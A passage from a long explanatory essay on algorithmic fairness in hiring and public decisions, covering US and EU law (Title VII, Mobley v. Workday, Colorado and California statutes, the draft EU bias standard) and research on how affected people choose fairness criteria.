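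Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics on unusually good terms. The company had 30 days to review a draft and could have confidential information removed, but it could not veto the findings. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems and have its efforts described in the paper. However, the researchers could not share the data and had to delete it when the agreement ended, so another team could repeat the analysis only with the company's permission. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily, and suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

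California has started by regulating the auditors. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent assessments of AI, CIO Dive reported. According to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the first requires a state agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules or refer the case to the Attorney General.

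A registered auditor may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. The auditor must also refuse the work if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Earlier versions of the bill set clearer limits, barring auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final version mentions neither period, so the limits will depend largely on how strictly the agency interprets "reasonably". Licensed accountants can qualify for an exemption from some of the reporting and independence requirements, and the state accountancy board would investigate complaints against them.

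The second law, SB 813, concerns the standards auditors will apply. As the bill stood in July, before further amendments, it would create a commission to write minimum standards for compliance with state law and more demanding standards for safety. The seven members would be two representatives of businesses that develop or use AI; one representative each for academia, civil society and workers; the president of the accountancy board; and the Attorney General. The two officials could send deputies. The commission would have to convene working groups to hear from others with an interest.

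Neither law imposes a general requirement to commission audits. MLex (2026) contrasts California's approach with Illinois's, which in July 2026 became the first US state to require third-party audits of large developers of the most advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the legislation in both states. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents SB 813 as a framework for assessing potential safety risks. The bill's July version directed the commission to consider safety, efficacy, reliability, security and robustness in its advanced standards, but did not mention fairness between groups or specify how an auditor should measure it.

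## What have lawmakers, courts and standards bodies decided?

Lawmakers have a good claim to set the standard that auditors measure AI systems against. Voters can replace legislators, but not philosophers or a company's fairness team. Courts that apply the law have to hear both sides and give reasons, and the losing side can usually appeal. The state can also enforce these decisions against a company that disagrees.

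Lawmakers' authority to decide what counts as fair helps only if they use it, and they often forbid unfair algorithms without defining unfairness. In *Algorithmic fairness*, Demirchyan (2025) reviewed AI bills before Congress and several state legislatures and found that none clearly defined the term. One New York bill, for example, prohibited "unjustified" differences in treatment or impact but did not explain what would justify a difference.

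### How a disparate impact claim works

Older US law is more specific and distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Disparate impact is especially relevant to software because a model can produce a large gap between groups without anyone intending it.

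In employment, the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A disparate impact claim under it has three steps:

1. The applicant identifies a hiring practice and shows that it selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity.

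As Demirchyan points out, the first step applies demographic parity, because it compares selection rates. But an employer that violates parity only has to justify the practice. Title VII therefore treats demographic parity as evidence of unfairness rather than as a requirement, much as Fleisher thinks fairness criteria should be treated.

The third step could be powerful when an employer can choose among many models. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the employer's model picks 60 men and 40 women for interviews. The impact ratio is 0.67, and 80 of the 100 people picked would do the job well. A second model would pick 54 men and 46 women, 79 of whom would do the job well, and its impact ratio would be 0.85. The statute does not specify how much performance an employer must give up to reduce a disparity, so a court would have to decide whether one fewer good candidate matters.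 Bell and colleagues' experiments suggest that such alternatives are often available, but a rejected applicant has to find one, usually without access to the vendor's model or data.

### Why employers cannot just adjust the cut-offs

Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers therefore cannot close a gap between groups in the simplest way, which is to give the disadvantaged group a lower cut-off.

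In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court also limited what employers can do after seeing a test's results. New Haven, Connecticut, had given firefighters exams for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

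The Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, which an employer may do only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates was not enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. The Court found no such evidence of either.

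The Court did allow employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that compares several models in advance and chooses the one with the smallest disparity therefore faces less legal risk than one that changes applicants' results afterwards. It is less clear how *Ricci* applies to a model trained by a vendor to keep selection rates close, as pymetrics did.

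These rules exclude certain remedies, not any fairness criterion. An employer may aim for equal error rates, but not by setting a separate cut-off for each race. That restriction also limits Hedden's suggestion to use different cut-offs for different groups. Title VII does not apply to a county's pretrial release decisions, but the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution makes it very hard for any government body to justify decisions based on race.

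### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on disparate impact. The order directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC had published guidance on assessing the adverse impact of hiring algorithms but later deleted it.

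An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue, but they are much less likely to have help from a federal agency that can investigate an employer and pay for the litigation. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, the law firm Fisher Phillips predicted that federal agencies would bring few or no new cases of this kind, and that private class actions and state claims would increase.

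In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned in a proposed policy statement that companies may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that the administration's proposal mentions Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. A company could therefore face federal objections if it adjusts a model to reduce a disparity and state objections if it doesn't. Both governments have democratic authority, so that authority doesn't settle which one the company should follow.

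### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private lawsuit began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer rejected him, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some plaintiffs received rejections within hours, which they say raises doubts that a person read their applications.

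Workday argued that employment discrimination law did not apply to it because it was not the applicants' employer. Judge Rita Lin let the case continue because the complaint adequately alleged that Workday was acting as an agent of its customers, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate impact claims. A vendor that is liable for its tool has a reason to test it even if its customers don't.

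In May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue an age discrimination claim together against Workday. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* reports that she found the company's alleged use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" indicated a unified policy. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, as HR Dive notes, but Lin disagreed. In July 2026, she also refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately. Until a higher court resolves the disagreement, older applicants' rights may depend on where they sue.

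Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a list of developments in the case, includes other rulings from 2026. Lin kept the claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there. But she ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the company does not have to give it to the plaintiffs.

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked the court to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments. The plaintiffs are challenging three features built by two companies, and each customer chooses which of them to use. Workday says there is no evidence that any of these features scored most of the people in the age group. It also says that employers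 make the hiring decisions, so a court could judge them only job by job.

This argument has some merit, since a single figure for all of Workday's customers could be misleading, as the pymetrics totals were. But if every applicant had to prove a disparity in one job at one employer, many would lack the data and money to try.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail at any employer. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. Finding a disparate impact requires comparing rejection rates between groups. Workday has not made that comparison here, but the plaintiffs have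 not made it for age either. Workday says their expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained does not include applicants' ages.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Almost four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the tools have a disparate impact, or what kind of disparity would be enough.

### Colorado's AI law and California's rules

In 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on the use of AI in important decisions about people. The law would have required developers and the organizations using their systems to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess the systems' impact and manage the risks, but it never took effect. Businesses objected to the burden, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. The state's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement during the lawsuit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's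 *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

On May 14, 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law, which had passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Its requirements begin on January 1, 2027. An organization must tell people when it uses an automated tool that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education, insurance, healthcare or public benefits. If the decision goes against someone, the organization has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then correct false information and ask for a review by someone with the authority to change the decision.

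These rights help an applicant whose record contains a mistake, but they are of little use against a disparity between groups, because a rejected applicant can't tell from one decision how the tool treated everyone else. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) also exempts organizations from correcting predictions or scores, and requires them to offer human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

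Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement begins. Applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and the act divides liability between developers and users according to fault. A contract cannot shift one party's liability for discrimination to the other. In October 2026, the attorney general's office published draft rules and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding and does not define such violations.

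California has relied more on existing discrimination law. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that state regulators consider employers responsible for discriminatory decisions even when AI made or heavily influenced them. Employment regulations that took effect in October 2025 also allow courts to consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, how good the tests were and how it responded to the results. The regulations give employers a reason to test, but employers still have to decide which disparities to look for.

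California's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's act. They cover fewer systems than the act because they apply only to larger or data-heavy businesses, and only when a tool substantially replaces human judgment (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Businesses must let affected people either opt out or appeal to a human reviewer. An employer is exempt from this requirement if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job and the tool does not unlawfully discriminate. Whether the exemption applies therefore depends partly on discrimination law.

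### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those used in employment, credit, education and welfare. Article 10 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, to examine the data used to train and test them for possible bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. *Standardised bias*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, observes that Article 10 sets out the principles but leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies.

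Those bodies write harmonised standards. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. Companies may comply in other ways, but most have a strong incentive to follow the standard. In October 2026, the EU cited the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, a standard on quality management.

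The standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment the same month and is still a draft. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes what the standard would require. The provider would first identify the groups at risk, starting with the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it would choose a metric, justify the choice and decide how large an error to tolerate. It would set these tolerances before testing and record everything in a "bias profile", which would become part of the system's technical documentation.

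The draft acknowledges that a system cannot optimize all the metrics at once. It would also prevent some of the problems in New York City's audits. A provider that has fixed its tolerances in advance cannot loosen them after seeing a bad result. The provider must also show that the system is acceptable, rather than assume it is until a test proves otherwise. When a group is small, the usual US significance test favours the employer, but under the draft, a lack of data should count against the provider.

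But two providers could follow the draft and build very different systems. In Napolitano's example, 100 candidates with blue shoes and 100 with red shoes apply for a job, and 50 of the blue-shoe candidates and 20 of the red-shoe candidates are qualified. A provider that chooses demographic parity might recommend 30 from each group. It would then recommend at least 10 unqualified red-shoe candidates and leave out at least 20 qualified blue-shoe candidates. Another provider might choose equal opportunity and recommend 80% of the qualified candidates in each group. If it recommended nobody else, it would pick 40 blue-shoe candidates and 16 red-shoe candidates. The impact ratio would be 0.4, low enough to raise concern under the US four-fifths rule, but the provider could still describe the system as fair in its bias profile.

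The draft would require providers to test their data and the system's outputs, but would only recommend testing what happens to people in practice. If employers followed a balanced set of recommendations selectively, the required tests would not detect it.

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them while the standards were unfinished, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

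### Who writes the standards?

A committee called JTC 21 is drafting the standards for CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organizations. National standards bodies vote on the drafts. Another 17 organizations with partner or liaison status can comment, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The public can comment too, but only late in the process. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 10* (2025) notes that the work is confidential until then.

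The Commission checks each draft before the public sees it. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that Commission officials blamed much of the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. JTC 21's working group on engineering aspects is responsible for the bias standard, according to the German standards body DIN's entry for the draft, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

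Engineers can judge how to measure an error rate reliably, but they have no special authority to decide which people should bear the errors. Parliament and the member states left the details to the committee, and its draft would leave the choice of metric to the provider, so the committee would not have to make that decision. The draft's stated scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" (a deployer is an organization that uses the system). This wording does not exclude other kinds of bias, but it makes the companies' own specifications part of the test.

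### The Facebook job advertisements

Two European equality bodies have ruled against Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements without waiting for the AI Act. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that the system discriminated by gender, and France's Défenseur des droits reached the same conclusion in October 2025. Both acted after an investigation by Global Witness, a campaign group, which had placed job advertisements without targeting men or women. In France, women made up 93% of the people who saw an advertisement for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics.

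Napolitano reports that Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision. Meta argued that its algorithms try to reach the people most likely to be interested, as a sports brand does when it advertises in a sports magazine. This may be accurate, since a system that predicts clicks well will show advertisements for preschool teachers to more women if more women than men click on them. But a woman who would like to be a mechanic loses the chance to apply because of what other women have clicked on, and she will probably never know.

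The equality bodies could reach this conclusion without choosing a metric or a tolerance because the gaps were large enough to fail almost any standard for ad delivery. A split of 55% to 45% would have been harder to judge. Neither body's decision binds a company as a court judgment does, so Meta could reject the French finding without defying a court.

New AI laws differ on whether they cover such a case. The AI Act classifies systems that target job advertisements as high-risk, while Colorado's act excludes advertising from the decisions it regulates.

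### How much of the choice do companies keep?

The law only partly specifies a criterion for fairness. Under Title VII, unequal selection rates are enough to start a case, but the outcome depends on whether the practice is justified. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum. Colorado's new act gives people information and an opportunity for review. Under the European draft, providers are asked to choose the criterion themselves.

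Lawmakers have good reasons not to impose one fairness criterion on every system. In Demirchyan's example, a tool diagnoses a life-threatening condition that is more common in one group. Demographic parity would make the tool less accurate and endanger patients. He suggests that legislators either give up demographic parity as a general standard or specify which criterion applies to each kind of system. The European draft avoids this problem by letting the provider choose a metric that suits the risk.

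This flexibility lets a developer pick whichever fairness criterion its system already meets, and lets a critic pick one that it fails. A written justification makes this harder only if someone independent reads it, and most high-risk systems under the AI Act do not need an external assessment before use. Napolitano notes that the bias profile would be available to the authorities but not to the people affected, who have no right to know in advance which metric the provider chose or how much error it accepted. The plaintiffs in the Workday case have a similar problem because the company's own bias tests are privileged.

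New York City makes employers publish their results, but they don't have to explain whether the measure suits the job. Under the European draft, providers would have to justify their measure but could keep the justification private. Legislators could require companies to justify their measure and publish both the justification and the results, without choosing the measure themselves. Applicants, researchers and courts could then at least see what the company had decided and challenge it.

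## Should the people affected choose, and what do they choose?

If companies had to publish and justify their fairness criteria, applicants could challenge a bad choice, but only after someone else had made it. Several philosophers argue that the people a system affects should have a say from the start. Whether that would work depends partly on what people choose when researchers ask them and how well they understand the options.

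### The political argument

In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong starts from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's point that different fairness criteria serve different people. A judge who uses COMPAS wants a high-risk label to be right as often as possible. A defendant who would not reoffend wants a low chance of wrongly getting that label, and no higher a chance than defendants of another race. Under the impossibility theorems, a tool usually cannot fully satisfy both, so whoever picks the criterion favours one set of interests over another. Wong concludes that the choice is political, even when an engineer makes it while tuning a model.

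Two moral principles support giving the people affected a say. The first is that it is generally wrong to impose a serious risk on people without their consent. Wong uses this only as an example, because critics doubt that consent can work for decisions that cover many people at once. A county, for instance, could never get every defendant and every possible crime victim to agree on a rule for pretrial release. The second is the all-affected principle, an ideal of democratic theory that people significantly affected by a decision ought to take part in making it, directly or through representatives.

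The people affected elect the legislators who write discrimination law, but legislators have mostly left the fairness criterion open, so voters have not chosen one even indirectly. This is a stronger objection to relying on elections than Wong's, which is that such laws change slowly and that algorithms can sort people by patterns that do not match any trait the law protects.

The argument assumes that people's disagreement is reasonable because more than one option is defensible. If Hedden is right that fairness never requires equal false positive rates, defendants still have an interest in equal rates but cannot demand them as a matter of fairness. Philosophers could therefore rule out some options before anyone else chooses, but so far they have disagreed too much to rule out many.

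### Himmelreich's objections and the replies

The best-known critic of this idea is the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, and makes five objections:

1. The calls rest on weak grounds, because AI does not by itself need democratic legitimation. It always operates inside some institution, such as a court, that already has the relevant power.
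2. They are redundant, because those institutions already have systems of governance.
3. Participation uses up resources, which leads to injustice. The most marginalized people have the least time, money and social capital to spend on it.
4. Broad participation is morally short-sighted and creates oversights and moral problems of its own.
5. It is the wrong response to the injustices that inspired the calls.

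Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. In a county that uses COMPAS, this might mean making officials answer publicly for the tool rather than convening an assembly of defendants.

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) dispute the first two objections. Social media networks and search engines did not exist before their algorithms, so there was no older institution to govern them. Even inside government, elected politicians may have little to do with the choice. Research on Dutch municipalities describes civil servants developing algorithms at their own discretion, without a government policy decision. The municipal example matters more for fairness criteria, because a welfare office's mistakes can cost people their income.

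Wielinga and Buijsman also offer a positive argument, which draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young's distinction between two forms of injustice, domination and oppression. People suffer domination when others can determine the conditions of their actions and they have no such power in return. They suffer oppression when institutions keep them from developing their abilities, or from expressing their experience where others can listen. Systems for recruitment, credit scoring and policing shape what people can do, but the people affected usually have no control over the developers. Wielinga and Buijsman infer that such systems dominate people unless the systems are under democratic control. A system ordered by an elected government would not dominate its citizens in this way, but it could still oppress a group whose views the government ignored.

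On Wielinga and Buijsman's view, a county would wrong its defendants by not asking them which fairness criterion they wanted, even if it happened to pick that one. The more common view is that participation matters because it produces better systems. Sune Holm, for example, argues that the legitimacy of an algorithm for medical referrals depends entirely on its accuracy and fairness.

The argument has two gaps. First, Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that Young did not say how much influence over someone's actions amounts to domination. If a little is enough, almost every product and regulation counts as domination. Second, people who have no say need only be given some say, which is much less than the final choice.

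The two sides are closer on the burdens of participation. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that participation can exploit people, for instance when a company uses their unpaid advice to make its system more profitable, and they recommend paying participants. They think it is unfair to ask people who cannot take part effectively, such as some benefit claimants who are too ill to work, and that officials must find another way to learn what those people need. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) rejects eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions but agrees that democratization may have drawbacks.

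### Who counts as affected?

The all-affected principle is hard to apply without a list of the people affected. A pretrial risk tool affects defendants, their families and the victims of crimes that released defendants commit, and nobody can identify those victims in advance. Himmelreich adds that companies can easily sell AI across borders, so the people affected by a system may be spread around the world. Limiting the list to the people the tool makes decisions about would leave out crime victims, whose safety Wong counts as a legitimate interest. It could also determine the result, since a panel of former defendants would probably choose different criteria from a panel of crime victims.

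In practice, other people often speak for those affected. Kiva, a US nonprofit, lets people lend small sums to borrowers in 79 countries, and its recommendation system influences which borrowers the lenders see. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, held three workshops to develop measures of how justly the system works. All nine participants were Kiva employees, so no borrower was there to correct a mistake about what borrowers wanted. The researchers chose employees because they will decide what Kiva changes and understand the trade-offs. But the researchers also report that employees tend to favour the concerns of whichever group they work with most closely. How well borrowers were represented therefore depended on which employees attended, and scheduling problems left some workshops without the intended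 mix of expertise.

### What people choose

Early surveys asked members of the public to compare algorithms. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, used an adaptive experiment, in which each answer determined the next question, so a few comparisons were enough to find the criterion that best matched a person's choices. Across two scenarios, one about crime and one about medical risk, demographic parity best matched most people's choices, even when the researchers explained the more complicated alternatives.

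*An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) found less agreement. The researchers recruited 502 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person compared two models for granting bail. One model equalized a property between racial groups and let a second property vary, and the other did the reverse. The properties were accuracy, the false positive rate, outcomes and whether the model considered race. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. But no preference was overwhelming, and in every trade-off some participants strongly preferred one side while others strongly preferred the other.

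More recently, researchers have let people design the whole fairness test. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people without AI expertise to assess a model that used 20 features from a well-known German data set to rate loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. In sessions of almost two hours, each participant chose which features to protect, which fairness criterion to apply to each, and how large a deviation from perfect fairness to accept.

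The analysis covers 26 participants. Their choices differed from normal practice in three ways. They protected six features on average, while experts who use this data set often select only age, gender and foreign-worker status. More than half wanted to protect people from unfair treatment based on whether they had registered a telephone. Twenty participants used different criteria for different features. And although demographic parity is one of the measures experts use most, nobody chose it. Among the 128 pairs of features and criteria, these were the most popular:

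| Criterion | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A criterion the participant designed | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Equal approval rates among people alike in legitimate respects | 18 |
| Similar people get similar results | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |

The popularity of counterfactual fairness should be interpreted with some caution, because the study used a simple version that changes one feature in an applicant's record and leaves the rest alone. A developer can fully satisfy this version by deleting that feature from the model, even if the remaining features still reveal the person's age or sex. Participants who chose it because they wanted to stop the model from discriminating might not have been satisfied with that result.

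Participants also set strict limits. They accepted an average deviation of 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign workers and others, and 6% for counterfactual fairness by age, whereas developers commonly allow about 10%. However, the question covered only how much unfairness they would accept and did not mention that a stricter limit might reduce accuracy or lead to more refused loans. Such limits can also be impractical. If a group has 25 members in the test data, changing one member's decision moves the group's approval rate by 4 percentage points.

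The sample was small and young, and most participants had a university degree. Luo and colleagues also excluded four participants from the analysis because these participants cared about which features the model should use to judge whether someone could repay, rather than about differences in its results. Excluding them made sense in a study of how people assess results, but the study therefore cannot show how many people think results are the right thing to assess.

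### Qualifications, quotas and public services

Most of the 40 people interviewed for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) gave a definition close to individual fairness, in which qualified candidates get the same treatment whatever their age, sex or origin. The interviews were about a system that suggests candidates to recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency where Kaya works. The interviewees were 10 recruiters, 16 other employees of the agency, 9 job seekers and 5 representatives of companies.

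Despite this agreement, the interviewees disagreed about what counts as a qualification, and therefore about which differences between candidates should matter. Some included personality or fit with the company's culture, which can easily favour people who resemble the existing staff.

Only one interviewee fully supported equal quotas, although another thought they might be necessary in some fields. Several preferred a shortlist that reflects the pool of qualified candidates. If 5 of 25 qualified candidates are women, about one in five people contacted should be a woman. This amounts to equal opportunity, because qualified men and women have the same chance of selection. It would not satisfy someone who thinks women are rare in the pool because of earlier discrimination.

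*Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent studies, analysed responses from 110 people who acted as auditors of 13 government systems, each judging up to three. Participants rated how risky a mistake would be, named the groups it might harm, and said which group the developers should prioritize, but they were not asked to choose a formal fairness criterion. On a five-point scale, their average risk rating was 4.3 for a system that detects immigration fraud and 3.2 for one that optimizes renewable energy production.

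In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers considered vulnerable in that scenario. On average, though, they found only about half of the groups on the researchers' lists. They usually noticed risks related to race and national origin, but often missed those related to age, gender or being a parent. The training may explain some of this pattern. Before starting, participants saw sample answers from Eric, a fictional social worker who cares about housing and employment, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have steered them towards questions of social equity. The results suggest that lay auditors can help find people whom a system might harm, but provide little evidence of how those auditors would divide the harm between groups.

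### What explanation improves

Most studies of fairness preferences assume that people understand what they are choosing. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Participants used FairAware, a dashboard for checking an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. It shows four measures of fairness, each with a plain explanation and an example, and combines them into an overall score. The researchers had built biases into artificial data, so they knew the right answers.

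Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly identified the group that fared worst on an attribute of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming an attribute such as gender instead of a group such as women, and 14 were wrong. Participants who spent longer on the task did better, but those who understood the measures better did not, probably because the dashboard shows at a glance which groups score worst.

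Participants' understanding remained low. After a tutorial, the median score on a test of how the measures and the overall score work was 39.6%. It rose to 43.2% after participants used the dashboard for about 15 minutes. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the questions were the same both times. The page of explanations was popular, but the 28 people who named it as especially helpful scored no better than the others. Participants already familiar with fairness measures felt more confident but did not clearly understand the tool better. Human resources employees scored no better than job seekers.

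Verheyden and colleagues suggest checking people's understanding before a group discussion and giving less weight to the opinions of those who misunderstood. The check is a good idea, but the weighting would conflict with the all-affected principle, because people who fail a test about a decision are still affected by it. It would be better to explain the options to them again.

Explaining a system also does less than one might expect to make people accept it. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Participants did not consider the algorithm fairer after learning how it worked, but they did after they could try other divisions, discuss them and overrule it, even though 80% of the groups kept its original division. They may have valued having a say, or they may have found no better division.

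In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk thinks the public needs a justification, in ordinary language, of the whole system in which a government algorithm is used. This justification should show how the system distributes benefits and burdens, and appeal to standards set through politics. Pamuk argues that publishing technical details mainly empowers AI experts from private companies, because the public cannot use the information. Telling individuals what to change to get a better result can also cause problems. Parents flagged by a child protection algorithm, for example, might feel forced to follow its advice about their private lives without being able to question it.

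A county could follow this advice by describing consequences to residents instead of asking them to choose between predictive parity and equal false positive rates. It would tell them that, in group A of the earlier worked example, one version of the tool wrongly flags 100 people and misses 100 true cases, while another wrongly flags 25 and misses 400. People can weigh those numbers without learning the names of the criteria.

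### Do the answers hold still?

The studies do not show a shared public view of fairness. Demographic parity came first in the 2019 experiment, but nobody chose it in the credit study. The difference in methods may explain much of this. Srivastava and colleagues inferred a criterion from people's choices between algorithms, while Luo and colleagues explained each criterion, including its strengths and limitations, and then let people pick. The samples and the decisions also differed, so it is impossible to tell which result is closer to what people want.

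Wording can change people's answers even within one study. In Jackson and colleagues' study, 90% of participants agreed that AI should consider people's needs and well-being, but 49.5% agreed that algorithms should pursue only their main goals and disregard people's needs, so about four in ten must have agreed with both statements. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the meaning of "main goal" may have been unclear. Either way, an official who wanted public support for a policy could have found it by choosing the question that favoured it. Replacing the public with experts would not solve the problem, because wording also influences philosophers, as the experiments with the disaster scenarios showed. Describing each option by both the cases it catches and the cases it misses would help.

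People also change their minds as they learn more. In the credit study, 10 of the 26 participants revised their priorities after working through the criteria, mostly by moving one feature up or down. This is a reason to give people time before recording their answers and to be suspicious of quick polls.

Self-interest is harder to measure, because most of these studies removed it. Luo and colleagues did not tell participants whether the model would approve them, since earlier research had found that people consider a system fairer when it favours them. A 2022 study by Martin and Waldman, which Wielinga and Buijsman discuss, similarly found that people considered an algorithm more legitimate when it produced a good result, provided its reasons were acceptable. Real applicants and defendants know what they stand to gain or lose, so they may choose differently from study participants.

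### Can a majority decide for a minority?

If people vote in their own interest, the larger group can shift errors onto the smaller one. Suppose a county has 1,000 residents who would never commit a crime, 800 from one group and 200 from another. One version of a risk tool wrongly flags 5% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller, or 40 people in each. Another version wrongly flags 8% of both, or 64 people and 16. Both versions wrongly flag 80 people in total, but a self-interested majority would choose the first by 800 votes to 200.

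Wielinga and Buijsman follow Young in recommending that disadvantaged groups be explicitly represented and that their representatives' views carry real weight. They leave open how to select the representatives. Elected representatives may be more widely accepted, while a lottery may select people who are more like those they represent.

Jackson and colleagues would concentrate on good discussion instead of demographic representation, because race, gender, age and income did not significantly predict how risky their participants thought the systems were. Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Participants rated risks in general, and never had to choose between a rule that would hurt their own group and one that would hurt another.

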